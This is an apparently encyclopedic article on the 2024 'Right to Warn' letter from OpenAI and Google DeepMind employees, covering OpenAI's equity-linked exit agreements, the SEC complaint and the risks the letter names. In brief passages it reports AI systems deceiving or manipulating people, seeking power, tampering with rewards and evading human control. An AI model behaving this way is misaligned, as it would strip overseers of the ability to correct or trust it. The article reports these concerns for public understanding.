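# The 2024 "Right to Warn" Letter from Frontier AI Employees

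## The letter, its signers and the dispute it entered

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on 4 June 2024. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind is Google's central AI laboratory. Both are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The signers asked all such companies to accept four principles that would let employees speak about the technology's risks without punishment. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

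The letter appeared on its own website and contains no allegation against any particular company. The accusations came in a New York Times article published the same day, which, according to VentureBeat, first brought the letter to public notice. Roose (2024), in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘reckless’ Race for Dominance*, which the NZ Herald reprinted, introduced the group and focused mostly on one of its organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance division that April. Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's term for a program that can do anything a human can. His one concrete example was something he had heard about OpenAI's partner Microsoft, that in 2022 it tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Some OpenAI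 staff believed that this version contained the unreleased model GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesman disputed the story at the time.

The group had formed only in the preceding weeks, after a dispute over OpenAI's exit contracts. Kokotajlo had refused to sign his, at the risk of losing shares worth about $1.7 million, and in May the news site Vox reported on the contents of the paperwork. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had earlier represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, then offered to represent Kokotajlo for free. Gazetteer SF reported that other people were already contacting Kokotajlo, and that he referred those who shared his views to Lessig. About a week after publication, Lessig was representing fifteen former OpenAI employees, about twice as many as had signed the letter. Little else is public about how the coalition formed. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*,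 a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites an Associated Press report that names Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, as the other organiser.

### Whistleblowers, contracts and equity

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to the public or to someone able to act on it. Two sorts of contract restrict AI company employees who might want to do this, and press reports often call both "NDAs". A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing an employer's non-public information. It has an ordinary business purpose, since a company would struggle to profit from research it could not keep secret. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even with information already public. OpenAI put non-disparagement terms to departing staff. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that these would have ruled out criticism indefinitely,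 even criticism based only on well-known facts.

Kokotajlo had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined OpenAI in 2022, and they still applied after he left. In 2024 he turned down the additional promise not to criticise the company. He could therefore tell a newspaper that OpenAI was reckless, but he could not freely support the claim with what he had seen inside. On the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, he said it was "tricky" to go into details for this reason.

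The exit agreements had force because employees stood to lose their vested equity. Technology companies pay staff partly in shares or similar units that are earned over several years, and the part already earned is vested. For an early employee of a fast-growing company, it can be most of what they own. The Decoder quotes Jacob Hilton, who later signed the letter, as saying he had accepted OpenAI's non-disparagement terms about a year earlier "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Threatening to take equity away is a form of retaliation, or punishment for speaking up, as are dismissal and lawsuits. By the time the letter appeared, OpenAI had already promised to drop the non-disparagement clauses. Hilton credited the company for that, but added in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* that staff might still fear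 being fired and sued for a disclosure.

### The argument

The signers begin with views they share with their employers. They believe in the benefits of AI but also see serious risks, which they note that AI companies, governments and outside experts have acknowledged. They are hopeful that scientists, policymakers and the public can help reduce these risks to an acceptable level. People outside the companies can only do this if they know what is happening inside them, and the rest of the letter is about why they mostly don't.

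The signers argue that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" are not enough to change this. They give no example, but OpenAI is an obvious one. It began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept formal control after the company set up a for-profit subsidiary. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to quit, Altman returned within days, and most of the board's members left. Carroll Wainwright, one of the signers, said when he left OpenAI in June 2024 that his faith in the nonprofit structure had "significantly waned".

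The companies know more than outsiders about what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their protective measures are, and how likely different kinds of harm are. In mid-2024 they had little obligation to share this information. The signers describe the companies' obligations as weak towards governments and non-existent towards civil society, and they do not trust every company to share the rest voluntarily. TIME pointed to the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023, which required AI companies to tell the Department of Commerce about their development and safety testing plans. Nothing required anyone to publish what the companies reported.

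The signers therefore conclude that current and former employees are "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable". But broad confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which may itself be failing to deal with the problem. Whistleblower law helps little, because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks break no law. Some signers also feared retaliation. They named no cases, but a disputed one became public around the same time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in an interview that the company had fired him partly over a security memo he had shared with its board. OpenAI's official reason was a leak. Zvi Mowshowitz, who retold the story in *OpenAI #8* on the blog thezvi, warned readers that they had only Aschenbrenner's side of it.

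The four principles follow from this diagnosis. In outline, a company that accepted them would give up contracts that forbid risk-related criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, tolerate open criticism, and not punish staff who publicly disclose confidential information after other routes have failed.

The letter's argument for relying on employees applies only "so long as there is no effective government oversight". Kokotajlo told Roose that he wanted a democratically accountable body in charge of AI development. On that view, employees who speak out are a stopgap until one exists, though even a good regulator would probably still need insiders to tell it where to look. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that the important information is secret. Kokotajlo was not entirely consistent with this when he said on *Hard Fork* that nobody needs OpenAI's internal secrets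 to understand the dangers of AGI. The two positions can be reconciled, since public knowledge may be enough to show that the technology is dangerous in general, while only insiders can say whether a given company tested a given model properly. But the letter's case for disclosing confidential material rests on that inside knowledge, and in June 2024 the group had very little of it to show.

### The thirteen signers

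Seven people signed by name and six anonymously. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind.

| Company | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 13 |

Five of the signers still worked at one of the companies. Four of them, all at OpenAI, withheld their names, which Kokotajlo put down to fear of retaliation. The fifth, Neel Nanda, signed by name. He leads a team at Google DeepMind that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. His reasons for signing differed from Kokotajlo's. Nanda said in a statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced, that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and no particular criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He thought that any company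 trying to build AGI had to earn public trust, and he wanted to make clear that the appeal "was not just about singling out OpenAI".

The five named OpenAI signers had all left the company. Kokotajlo had spent two years there, mainly forecasting AI progress, and by 2024 he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 per cent and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. William Saunders had worked there for three years, most recently on the Superalignment team, which was meant to keep more powerful future systems under control. Wainwright, who trained as a physicist, had helped to write the InstructGPT paper, which developed the method of training language models on human feedback used for ChatGPT. Ziegler had worked on early versions of such techniques between 2018 and 2021. Hilton, a former researcher, now runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety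 research organisation. Ramana Kumar, the remaining named signer, was a former research engineer at Google DeepMind who had studied, among other things, how AI systems might tamper with the rewards that train them.

Some of the signers continued their dispute with OpenAI. Fortune (2025) lists Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright among the former employees behind an April 2025 court filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

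Press reports misdescribed the signers in several ways, and one of the mistakes has persisted. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* described them as current and former employees of companies "like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic", and both TechRepublic and Silicon Republic also named Anthropic as a third employer. None of the named signers worked at Anthropic, a rival frontier AI company, in June 2024, and all six anonymous signers gave OpenAI as their affiliation. The only link is Nanda, whose entry reads "currently Google DeepMind, formerly Anthropic". The phrase "current and former employees" barely covers him, and it gives the impression that the protest came from inside three companies rather than two. (Saunders and Ziegler have since gone to work for Anthropic, which may add to the confusion.) Roose's article also counted nine OpenAI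 insiders, though the published list has eleven, and The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up* (2024) said most of the signers were anonymous, though only six of the thirteen were.

The letter's three endorsers, Bengio, Hinton and Russell, gave it scientific standing. Bengio and Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Hinton was also a former insider of a sort, having left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, directs its Center for Human-Compatible AI. He told The Drum that the letter was "quite brave and effective, particularly as it's coming from the inside".

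### AI ethics and AI safety

The letter entered a long-running dispute between two communities that distrust the same companies for different reasons. The AI ethics community researches and campaigns mainly against present harms of AI, such as discrimination, labour abuses and concentrated corporate power. The AI safety community is concerned mainly with severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Much of the dispute is over which harms get attention. When an open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, some progressive critics replied that talk of an apocalyptic future distracted from what AI companies were already doing, as TIME reported that year. People in AI safety complained that the most severe risks were hard to raise at all, a difficulty the Center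 for AI Safety described when it published its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The safety community's background also drew suspicion. Several of the former OpenAI employees behind the 2024 letter had ties to effective altruism, a utilitarian-inspired movement whose critics accuse it of promoting doomsday scenarios.

The signers' choice of risks stood out against this background. The 2023 statement is a single sentence about extinction, which it ranks with pandemics and nuclear war. The 2024 letter lists the entrenchment of existing inequalities first, then manipulation and misinformation, then loss of control and human extinction. TechRepublic remarked that it included both social and existential threats. The signers' demand covered both kinds, since a contract that stops an employee from reporting a dangerous model also stops her from reporting a discriminatory one. Some people at OpenAI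 already wanted the two camps to work together. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned in May 2024 and did not sign, said that she shared the safety team's worries and had others about inequality, rights and the environment. In Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024), she warns that technology companies can weaken their critics when they "sow division" among them. The signers briefly acknowledged earlier critics, writing "We are not the first to encounter or speak about these issues", but did not name them. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), thought of Haugen and of Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired from its AI ethics team. Still, the letter gives inequality and misinformation only a few words in one sentence, and all seven named signers have made their careers in AI safety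 or close to it. Newton expected readers to see in the letter whatever they already thought of the AI safety movement.

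## OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC

The signers' complaint about restrictive contracts drew on documents that had become public weeks earlier. On 17 May 2024 Vox (2024) described what OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign, and on 22 May a second Vox report added leaked copies. The central passage of the first report, which the programmer Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, describes an agreement that barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

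### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange. Employees held units in a set of holding companies, which normally vested over four years, a quarter at the end of the first year and the rest monthly. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release, a promise not to sue over anything that had happened up to that point. If they didn't sign, the company would cancel all their units, including the vested ones, and they would have to return money it had already paid out on the units. The clause did not mention criticism of the company, but it required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which left OpenAI free to add terms that had little to do with lawsuits.

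Under OpenAI's (2024) release, a departing employee kept her vested units and received nothing else. In return, she gave up her legal claims as far as the law allowed, including claims for retaliation or under whistleblower law. She also promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. This promise had no end date and also protected the company's officers, directors and investors. She had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and she was liable if any of them broke that secrecy. If she violated any of these terms, OpenAI could demand the units back, along with its legal fees.

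This text makes only the agreement's terms confidential, whereas Vox claimed that its existence was secret too. The difference probably mattered little in practice, because a former employee who admitted that she had promised not to criticise OpenAI would already have disclosed a term. Vox also published more than one version of the paperwork, so other people may have signed stricter wording.

The holding company's rules gave departing employees 60 days to sign the release, but the release itself expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week to review it, an OpenAI representative said the company needed it signed within the seven days. A second employee, who wanted two more weeks, received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". People who signed also had to confirm that they were not under duress and had either hired a lawyer or chosen not to.

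Companies often ask departing staff for such promises, but they usually pay extra severance in return. OpenAI offered only what the employee had already earned. This was unusual enough that people familiar with the industry misread it at first. In a discussion of Kokotajlo's case on LessWrong, a forum popular in AI safety, one participant assumed that he had lost unvested equity, which people forfeit by quitting anyway, but later added a correction calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". It is less clear that a court would have stopped OpenAI, which could have argued that the units had carried this condition from the start because the employees' grant agreements already required a release.

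The company could also pressure former employees without cancelling their units. The units had no public market, so former employees could sell them only in a tender offer, where OpenAI lets investors buy units from staff. An OpenAI entity decided who could take part, and nobody could transfer units in any other way without consent. According to Vox, one former employee declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer. The company then dropped its threat to cancel his units but told him he could not join future tender offers unless he signed, which meant he might never be able to sell them.

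The same rules also let OpenAI buy out a former employee at fair market value at any time, which would end her share in any later growth. OpenAI could also cancel the units of someone it removed because it judged in good faith that her continued membership was "materially adverse" to its interests. A harsh public critic might reasonably have worried about that wording.

### Kokotajlo and Saunders

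Before any of this was public, Kokotajlo had refused to sign. On LessWrong he estimated that the equity he gave up was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and he confirmed that this meant losing $85 for every $15 kept. At the reported value of about $1.7 million, that implies total wealth of about $2 million, with about $300,000 left. These figures are rough because he said the equity was hard to value. He was not yet sure what criticism he would want to make, and he said he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

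Kokotajlo may have lost nothing in the end, though he could not have known in April that the company would give in. OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. By that wording he still had his equity, but reports from that spring don't make clear whether he could sell it.

Unlike Kokotajlo, Saunders signed the agreement when he resigned in February 2024. TIME reported that he did so to keep the right to sell his equity. By June OpenAI had told him that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. He gave TIME an interview but still thought that he might "never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars" as a result. His public criticism of OpenAI went against the agreement he had signed, so he had to trust the company not to enforce it.

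If former employees promise not to criticise a company and not to reveal that promise, outsiders learn very little from how few of them complain. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that people who had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement should probably not hold roles in which others would take their silence as a good sign. The same person saw no problem with ordinary confidentiality agreements, and had signed at least three with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk. Another participant was more concerned about these, having met many people who shared almost nothing about a company because they were unsure what their agreement covered.

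### OpenAI's reversal

OpenAI first told Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign the exit agreements. Sources close to the company thought this was a change of policy. When Vox asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day, 18 May, Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He wrote that the company had never used it, that he had not known about it and that he should have. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month before.

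The leaked documents make these accounts hard to accept in full. Altman had signed the 2023 holding company agreement, which contained the cancellation clause, in all three places on its signature page. Kwon's signature was on an exit letter giving the recipient 60 days to sign a release or lose her units. Executives do sign long documents they haven't read closely, so this doesn't prove that Altman knew. But company representatives were still using the equity threat that spring to hurry people into signing, and one of them described this as doing things "by the book". Altman and other executives answered staff questions about the contract at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). In 2025, Fortune reported on a court declaration in which Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused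 Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of company practices and how involved he was in them.

OpenAI backed down further in its memo of 23 May, promising not to cancel vested units or enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms that former employees had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork. Twelve days later, in the first of its four principles, the letter asked roughly the same of every company.

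OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) so described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. It is unclear how many people remained bound, and those who did could not easily speak about it.

Confidentiality duties stayed in force for everyone. OpenAI's release defined proprietary information broadly enough to include the company's policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". The company also kept control over share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. Kelsey Piper, who wrote the Vox report, wanted a firm commitment that the company would never exclude anyone from a sale for criticising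 it or refusing to sign something, but OpenAI had not yet given one.

Former employees' money can stay tied up for a long time even if nobody wants to punish them. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, had about $700,000 in shares that he could not legally sell until some time after the company's stock market listing. Roytburg (2026) interviewed him for *‘I’m just stuck’* after he had publicly called the leading AI companies overvalued. Ho's account contains no hint of retaliation, but it shows that former staff can have a strong financial interest in the company's reputation even when their contracts contain no threat.

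### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI's apology left open whether the agreements had been legal. On 1 July 2024 the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor protection laws. The firm asked him to investigate, in support of a complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers had already filed. The Washington Post obtained both documents from a congressional source, according to Whistleblower Network News, and reported on them on 13 July. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes the firm's description of its clients as "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, so it is unclear whether any of them had also signed the June letter.

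The lawyers relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which the agency adopted under the Dodd-Frank financial reform law of 2010. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An agreement's wording alone can violate the rule, even if the company never punishes anyone. OpenAI's private status was not an obvious defence, because private companies also have investors.

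The SEC had acted against companies over confidentiality terms before. In 2015 it sanctioned KBR, an engineering company, even though KBR had agreed to correct its confidentiality statement. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over terms in its agreements with clients. The whistleblowers' lawyers therefore argued that OpenAI's reforms were no reason to drop the matter, and that other AI companies would draw conclusions from the SEC's response. Legal Dive quotes the lawyers as alleging that OpenAI had demanded illegal terms in exchange for employment as well as severance payments, so the allegation would also cover contracts people signed when they joined.

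The lawyers listed four kinds of violation, which the Office of Senator Warren (2024) quotes in a later letter to Altman. The leaked exit release contains terms that match each one, though it may not have been among the documents the SEC received.

| Alleged violation | Corresponding terms in the leaked 2024 release |
|---|---|
| Non-disparagement terms made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC | The ban covers statements to any third party and doesn't mention the SEC. A separate paragraph lets employees give information to any state or federal agency |
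| Employees needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities | Disclosing proprietary information requires written consent from the chief operating officer. That paragraph makes no exception for authorities |
| Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law | Employees must keep the terms secret forever, with exceptions for legal duties and some protected rights |
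| Employees had to waive the payments that Congress intended for whistleblowers | Employees waive any monetary recovery if an agency pursues claims on their behalf |

The first allegation looks the weakest under this version of the contract, because OpenAI could point to the paragraph about agencies. But that paragraph names only two agencies, both concerned with employment, and an employee with a week to decide would have had to work out whether it overrode the consent requirement several pages later. Many would probably have assumed that it didn't. The waiver of payments is also ambiguous, because another paragraph in the release limits it to money from OpenAI, and the SEC pays whistleblower awards from its own fund.

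The complaint was narrower than the letter. The SEC rule protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. It does not protect an employee who tells a journalist about a dangerous model, or who reports a risk that breaks no securities law. Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, it would have removed some unlawful clauses but left most of the signers' problem unsolved.

According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy respected employees' rights and that it had already changed its processes. Neither point addresses whether the earlier contracts broke the rule.

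### The letters from Congress

Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July, and Kwon replied on 31 July. His reply, as Senator Warren's office describes it, went further than the May memo. He wrote that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees and had sent a follow-up notice in July, and he mentioned no exception for mutual agreements. He also said the company had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024 and that its handbook allowed staff to report to any government agency.

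The staff of Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who had campaigned against restrictive confidentiality agreements for over a decade, asked OpenAI for the records on 19 and 29 July. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) sent Altman three questions, with a deadline of 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities in that time, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. The last question concerned the alleged consent requirement, but a low number would have been hard to interpret, because employees might have ignored the requirement or been discouraged by it from asking.

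Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, followed with a longer letter on 8 August and asked for answers by 22 August. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone who used it. They also asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. The answer mattered because the handbook's permission to approach the government would not help much if an employee's contract still required consent. Other questions covered Altman's outside investments and the company's safety reviews. The lawmakers wrote that Microsoft had since admitted to the unapproved test in India. If that is right, Kokotajlo's one concrete example in June was correct. However, they wrongly attributed Kokotajlo's own statement of lost confidence in OpenAI to the open letter.

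The lawmakers' letters did not oblige OpenAI to answer, and neither Grassley's letter nor the one from Warren and Trahan appears to have drawn a public reply. The SEC appears to have announced no decision on the complaint. The agency normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have examined the agreements and closed the case without announcing it, or never opened one.

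## The risks the letter names, from inequality to loss of control

The signers wanted employees to be free to discuss a wide range of dangers, not only securities violations. The letter's second paragraph lists risks that "range from the further entrenchment of existing inequalities", through "manipulation and misinformation", to a loss of control over autonomous AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". This wording treats inequality as an existing problem that AI could make worse. The signers describe extinction as a possible result of losing control, not of the other risks, although some journalists linked it to those as well.

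The signers don't rank the risks by importance or likelihood, or say who among them worries about which, though the order may run from the mildest to the most severe or from the present to the future. Ziegler gave a longer list of the signers' concerns in an Associated Press interview that Newsday carried: fairness, misuse of products, job losses, manipulation by highly realistic AI, and "catastrophic" risks from out-of-control systems. Misuse and job losses do not appear in the letter's sentence, so "range from" probably introduces examples rather than a complete list. That would also explain why the sentence leaves out cyberattacks and weapons, which several of its references cover.

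### The nine references

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* ends with nine short quotations, three each from AI companies, governments and other experts, to show that others have acknowledged these risks. The quotations help the argument because a company can't easily call its employees alarmist for repeating what it has published.

The letter's quotations from companies are mostly about future systems. The one from *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on OpenAI's strategy, joins two separate clauses. Near the beginning, OpenAI wrote that AGI would bring serious risks of misuse, accidents and "societal disruption". Much later, it wrote that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". Joined together, the clauses make OpenAI seem to call societal disruption an existential risk, which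 it didn't quite do. The essay also names bias and job displacement among the questions society will face, but the signers did not quote that sentence, which would have helped them. OpenAI's later page *How we think about safety and alignment* would have suited them better, since it covers both rising inequality and AI systems that undermine human control.

The signers took three passages from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). One is about AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, another about disruption to employment and power structures, and the last about faults that AI systems already show, such as toxicity and bias. None of the letter's other company quotations mentions bias. Anthropic listed it among the ways AI behaviour can differ from what developers intend, not as a form of discrimination, and thought some of these faults might resemble the problems of human-level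 AI. The original list continues with sycophancy and "a stated desire for power". The signers left these out, even though a desire for power has more to do with loss of control than any of the faults they quoted.

The Google DeepMind quotation covers cyberattacks, deception, manipulation, weapons and unintended harmful actions by AI systems. Its wording matches Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), though the signers omitted that the company attributed the view to researchers. Shevlane (2023) had used almost the same words in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, published on the company's website that May, but called such abilities "plausible (though uncertain)". He contrasted these extreme risks with misleading statements and biased decisions, which researchers already had tests for.

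The government quotations focus more on social harms and deliberate misuse. The one from the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced workers, weaker competition and threats to national security. The British government adds that AI could concentrate "unaccountable power into the hands of a few", which is close to a central worry of AI ethics, and mentions disinformation, cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The signers also quote a passage on cybersecurity, biotechnology and "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of an international AI summit held in Britain in November 2023. None of the three quotations mentions loss of control. However, the words "such risks" in the Bletchley passage refer to an earlier sentence about misuse and unintended problems of control, which the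 signers left out.

The letter quotes experts from three different camps. Over 250 people signed one of the quoted sources, the *Statement on AI Harms and Policy*, which came out of FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The quoted part covers biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare and language models that worsen "manipulation and misinformation". The letter uses the same phrase in its own sentence about risks, so its signers may have borrowed it. The quotation ends before its main clause, so readers don't learn what the FAccT researchers concluded from these harms.

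Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 call for a pause, come closest to the letter signers' position. They describe bias, disinformation, democratic erosion and job losses as present problems, and say that people "simultaneously" face larger risks from more powerful systems. The remaining quotation, a sentence from the Center for AI Safety, is the only one of the nine that contains the word "extinction". According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed that sentence. The letter's signers listed it under experts, but it is also their best evidence that the companies' leaders took extinction seriously.

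| Quotation from | Inequality, jobs and power | Manipulation and misinformation | Attacks and weapons | Loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Societal disruption, unspecified | – | Misuse, unspecified | Drastic accidents; "existential" risks |
| Anthropic | Bias; changes to employment and power structures | Dishonest AI systems | – | AI systems with conflicting goals |
| Google DeepMind | – | AI systems that deceive and manipulate people | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | Harmful actions nobody intended |
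| US government | Discrimination; displaced workers; weaker competition | Fraud and disinformation | Threats to national security | – |
| UK government | Unaccountable power held by a few | Disinformation; damaged trust | Cyberattacks; chemical weapons | – |
| Bletchley Declaration | – | – | Cybersecurity and biotechnology | Catastrophic harm, cause unspecified |
| FAccT statement | Biased algorithms in healthcare | Both, made worse by language models | – | – |
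| Encode Justice and Future of Life Institute | Algorithmic bias; displaced workers | Disinformation; democratic erosion | – | "Larger-scale risks", unspecified |
| Center for AI Safety | – | – | – | Extinction |

Five of the nine quotations specifically mention inequality, jobs or concentrated power, but only one of those five comes from a company. Only the Anthropic and Google DeepMind quotations mention AI systems that act against human intentions. This fits some progressive critics' suspicion that companies would rather discuss distant dangers than present ones, but it is weak evidence because the signers chose the quotations and OpenAI's essay did mention bias.

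### What counts as "risk-related"

The signers use the phrase "risk-related" six times across their four principles but never define it, so their list of risks is the only real guide to its meaning. By that list, an employee who warned that a hiring model rejected disabled applicants would have the same protection as one who warned that a model was evading its controls. TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* similarly described potential whistleblowers' claims as ranging from employment discrimination to human extinction.

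Even on a generous reading, the principle on open criticism covers only concerns about a company's "technologies". A complaint about the pay of workers who label training data might not qualify, although labour abuses are a major subject in AI ethics. Poor security is another borderline case. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, describes long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen GPT-4. Such a weakness concerns the company's practices more than its technology, but it would be strange if a "right to warn" excluded it.

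The signers also don't say who would decide such cases. Open wording helps an employee as long as the company interprets it in good faith. Otherwise, she may learn that her concern was not "risk-related" only after raising it. The uncertainty is most dangerous for someone who publishes confidential information, because she could lose her job or be sued if she misjudges the boundary. Companies also have a reason to dislike the vagueness, since almost any internal document about a product could be connected to some risk.

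A sceptic could object that the letter's range of concerns is broad in name only, and that the signers really wanted protection for warnings about advanced AI. The letter's title refers to advanced AI, and the signers address their demands to "advanced AI companies". The Associated Press noted that all three endorsers had warned that future AI systems could threaten humanity's existence. No prominent AI ethics scholar endorsed the letter, and the signers could cite the FAccT statement without asking anyone who had signed it.

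Saunders's Senate testimony in September 2024 supports this objection. He attached the letter, but his own examples mostly concerned the more extreme risks it lists. He thought it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years, and warned of AI systems that conduct cyberattacks on their own or help to create new biological weapons. He said OpenAI's newly announced o1 model could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that nobody knew how to keep AGI safe and under control. He expected radical changes to employment, but did not mention bias, inequality or misinformation.

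One signer's short statement is limited evidence of what the whole group cared about. Saunders had worked on controlling future systems, so he spoke about what he knew, and he told the senators that his fellow witnesses might have other concerns. Ziegler's list was much wider. Nobody outside the group knows what the six anonymous signers cared about most. The absence of ethics scholars is also hard to interpret, because it isn't public whom the organisers asked. They put the coalition together within weeks and may have just approached people they already knew.

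The sceptic is probably right about the named signers' priorities, given their careers, but the principles would also protect employees with other concerns. Ending non-disparagement agreements, for example, would free a company's fairness researchers to criticise it too. The anonymous reporting process may be narrower in practice, because it depends on an independent organisation with "relevant expertise", and a body that specialises in dangerous AI capabilities may not be good at judging a complaint about discrimination. The signers don't say whether one organisation should handle every kind of risk.

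### The list in the news of 4 and 5 June

The first reports put other concerns ahead of extinction. Roose opened his New York Times article with recklessness and secrecy at OpenAI rather than the signers' list of risks. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) had a headline about protecting whistleblowers, explained the letter's importance by concerns over the "accuracy, safety and fairness" of AI products, and never mentioned extinction. Kelly's CNN article, *OpenAI insiders’ open letter warns of ‘serious risks’*, and a CNBC report republished as Newsio's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's serious risk* (2024) both opened with transparency and the protection of employees, without specifying the risks.

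Other outlets listed the risks near the top of their articles. MacRumors' *OpenAI Employees Warn of Advanced AI Dangers* (2024) names all three kinds in its second paragraph, in nearly the signers' words. The Washington Post's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, by Verma and Tiku, starts with "grave risks to humanity". It then lists inequality, misinformation and AI systems that could "become autonomous and cause significant death", a milder outcome than extinction.

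Singh's (2024) Reuters article, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind's current and former employees warn about AI risks*, had a neutral headline but garbled the list of risks. It moved inequality to the end, directly before the clause about extinction, which made inequality seem like a possible cause of extinction too. It also referred to "the loss of independent AI systems", as if people might lose the systems rather than control over them. A day later, Robson's (2024) article for the business news site Verdict, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*, went further. It mentioned extinction in the first paragraph, then described misinformation and inequality as steps that could ultimately lead to it. It left out loss of control, the only risk the signers had connected with extinction.

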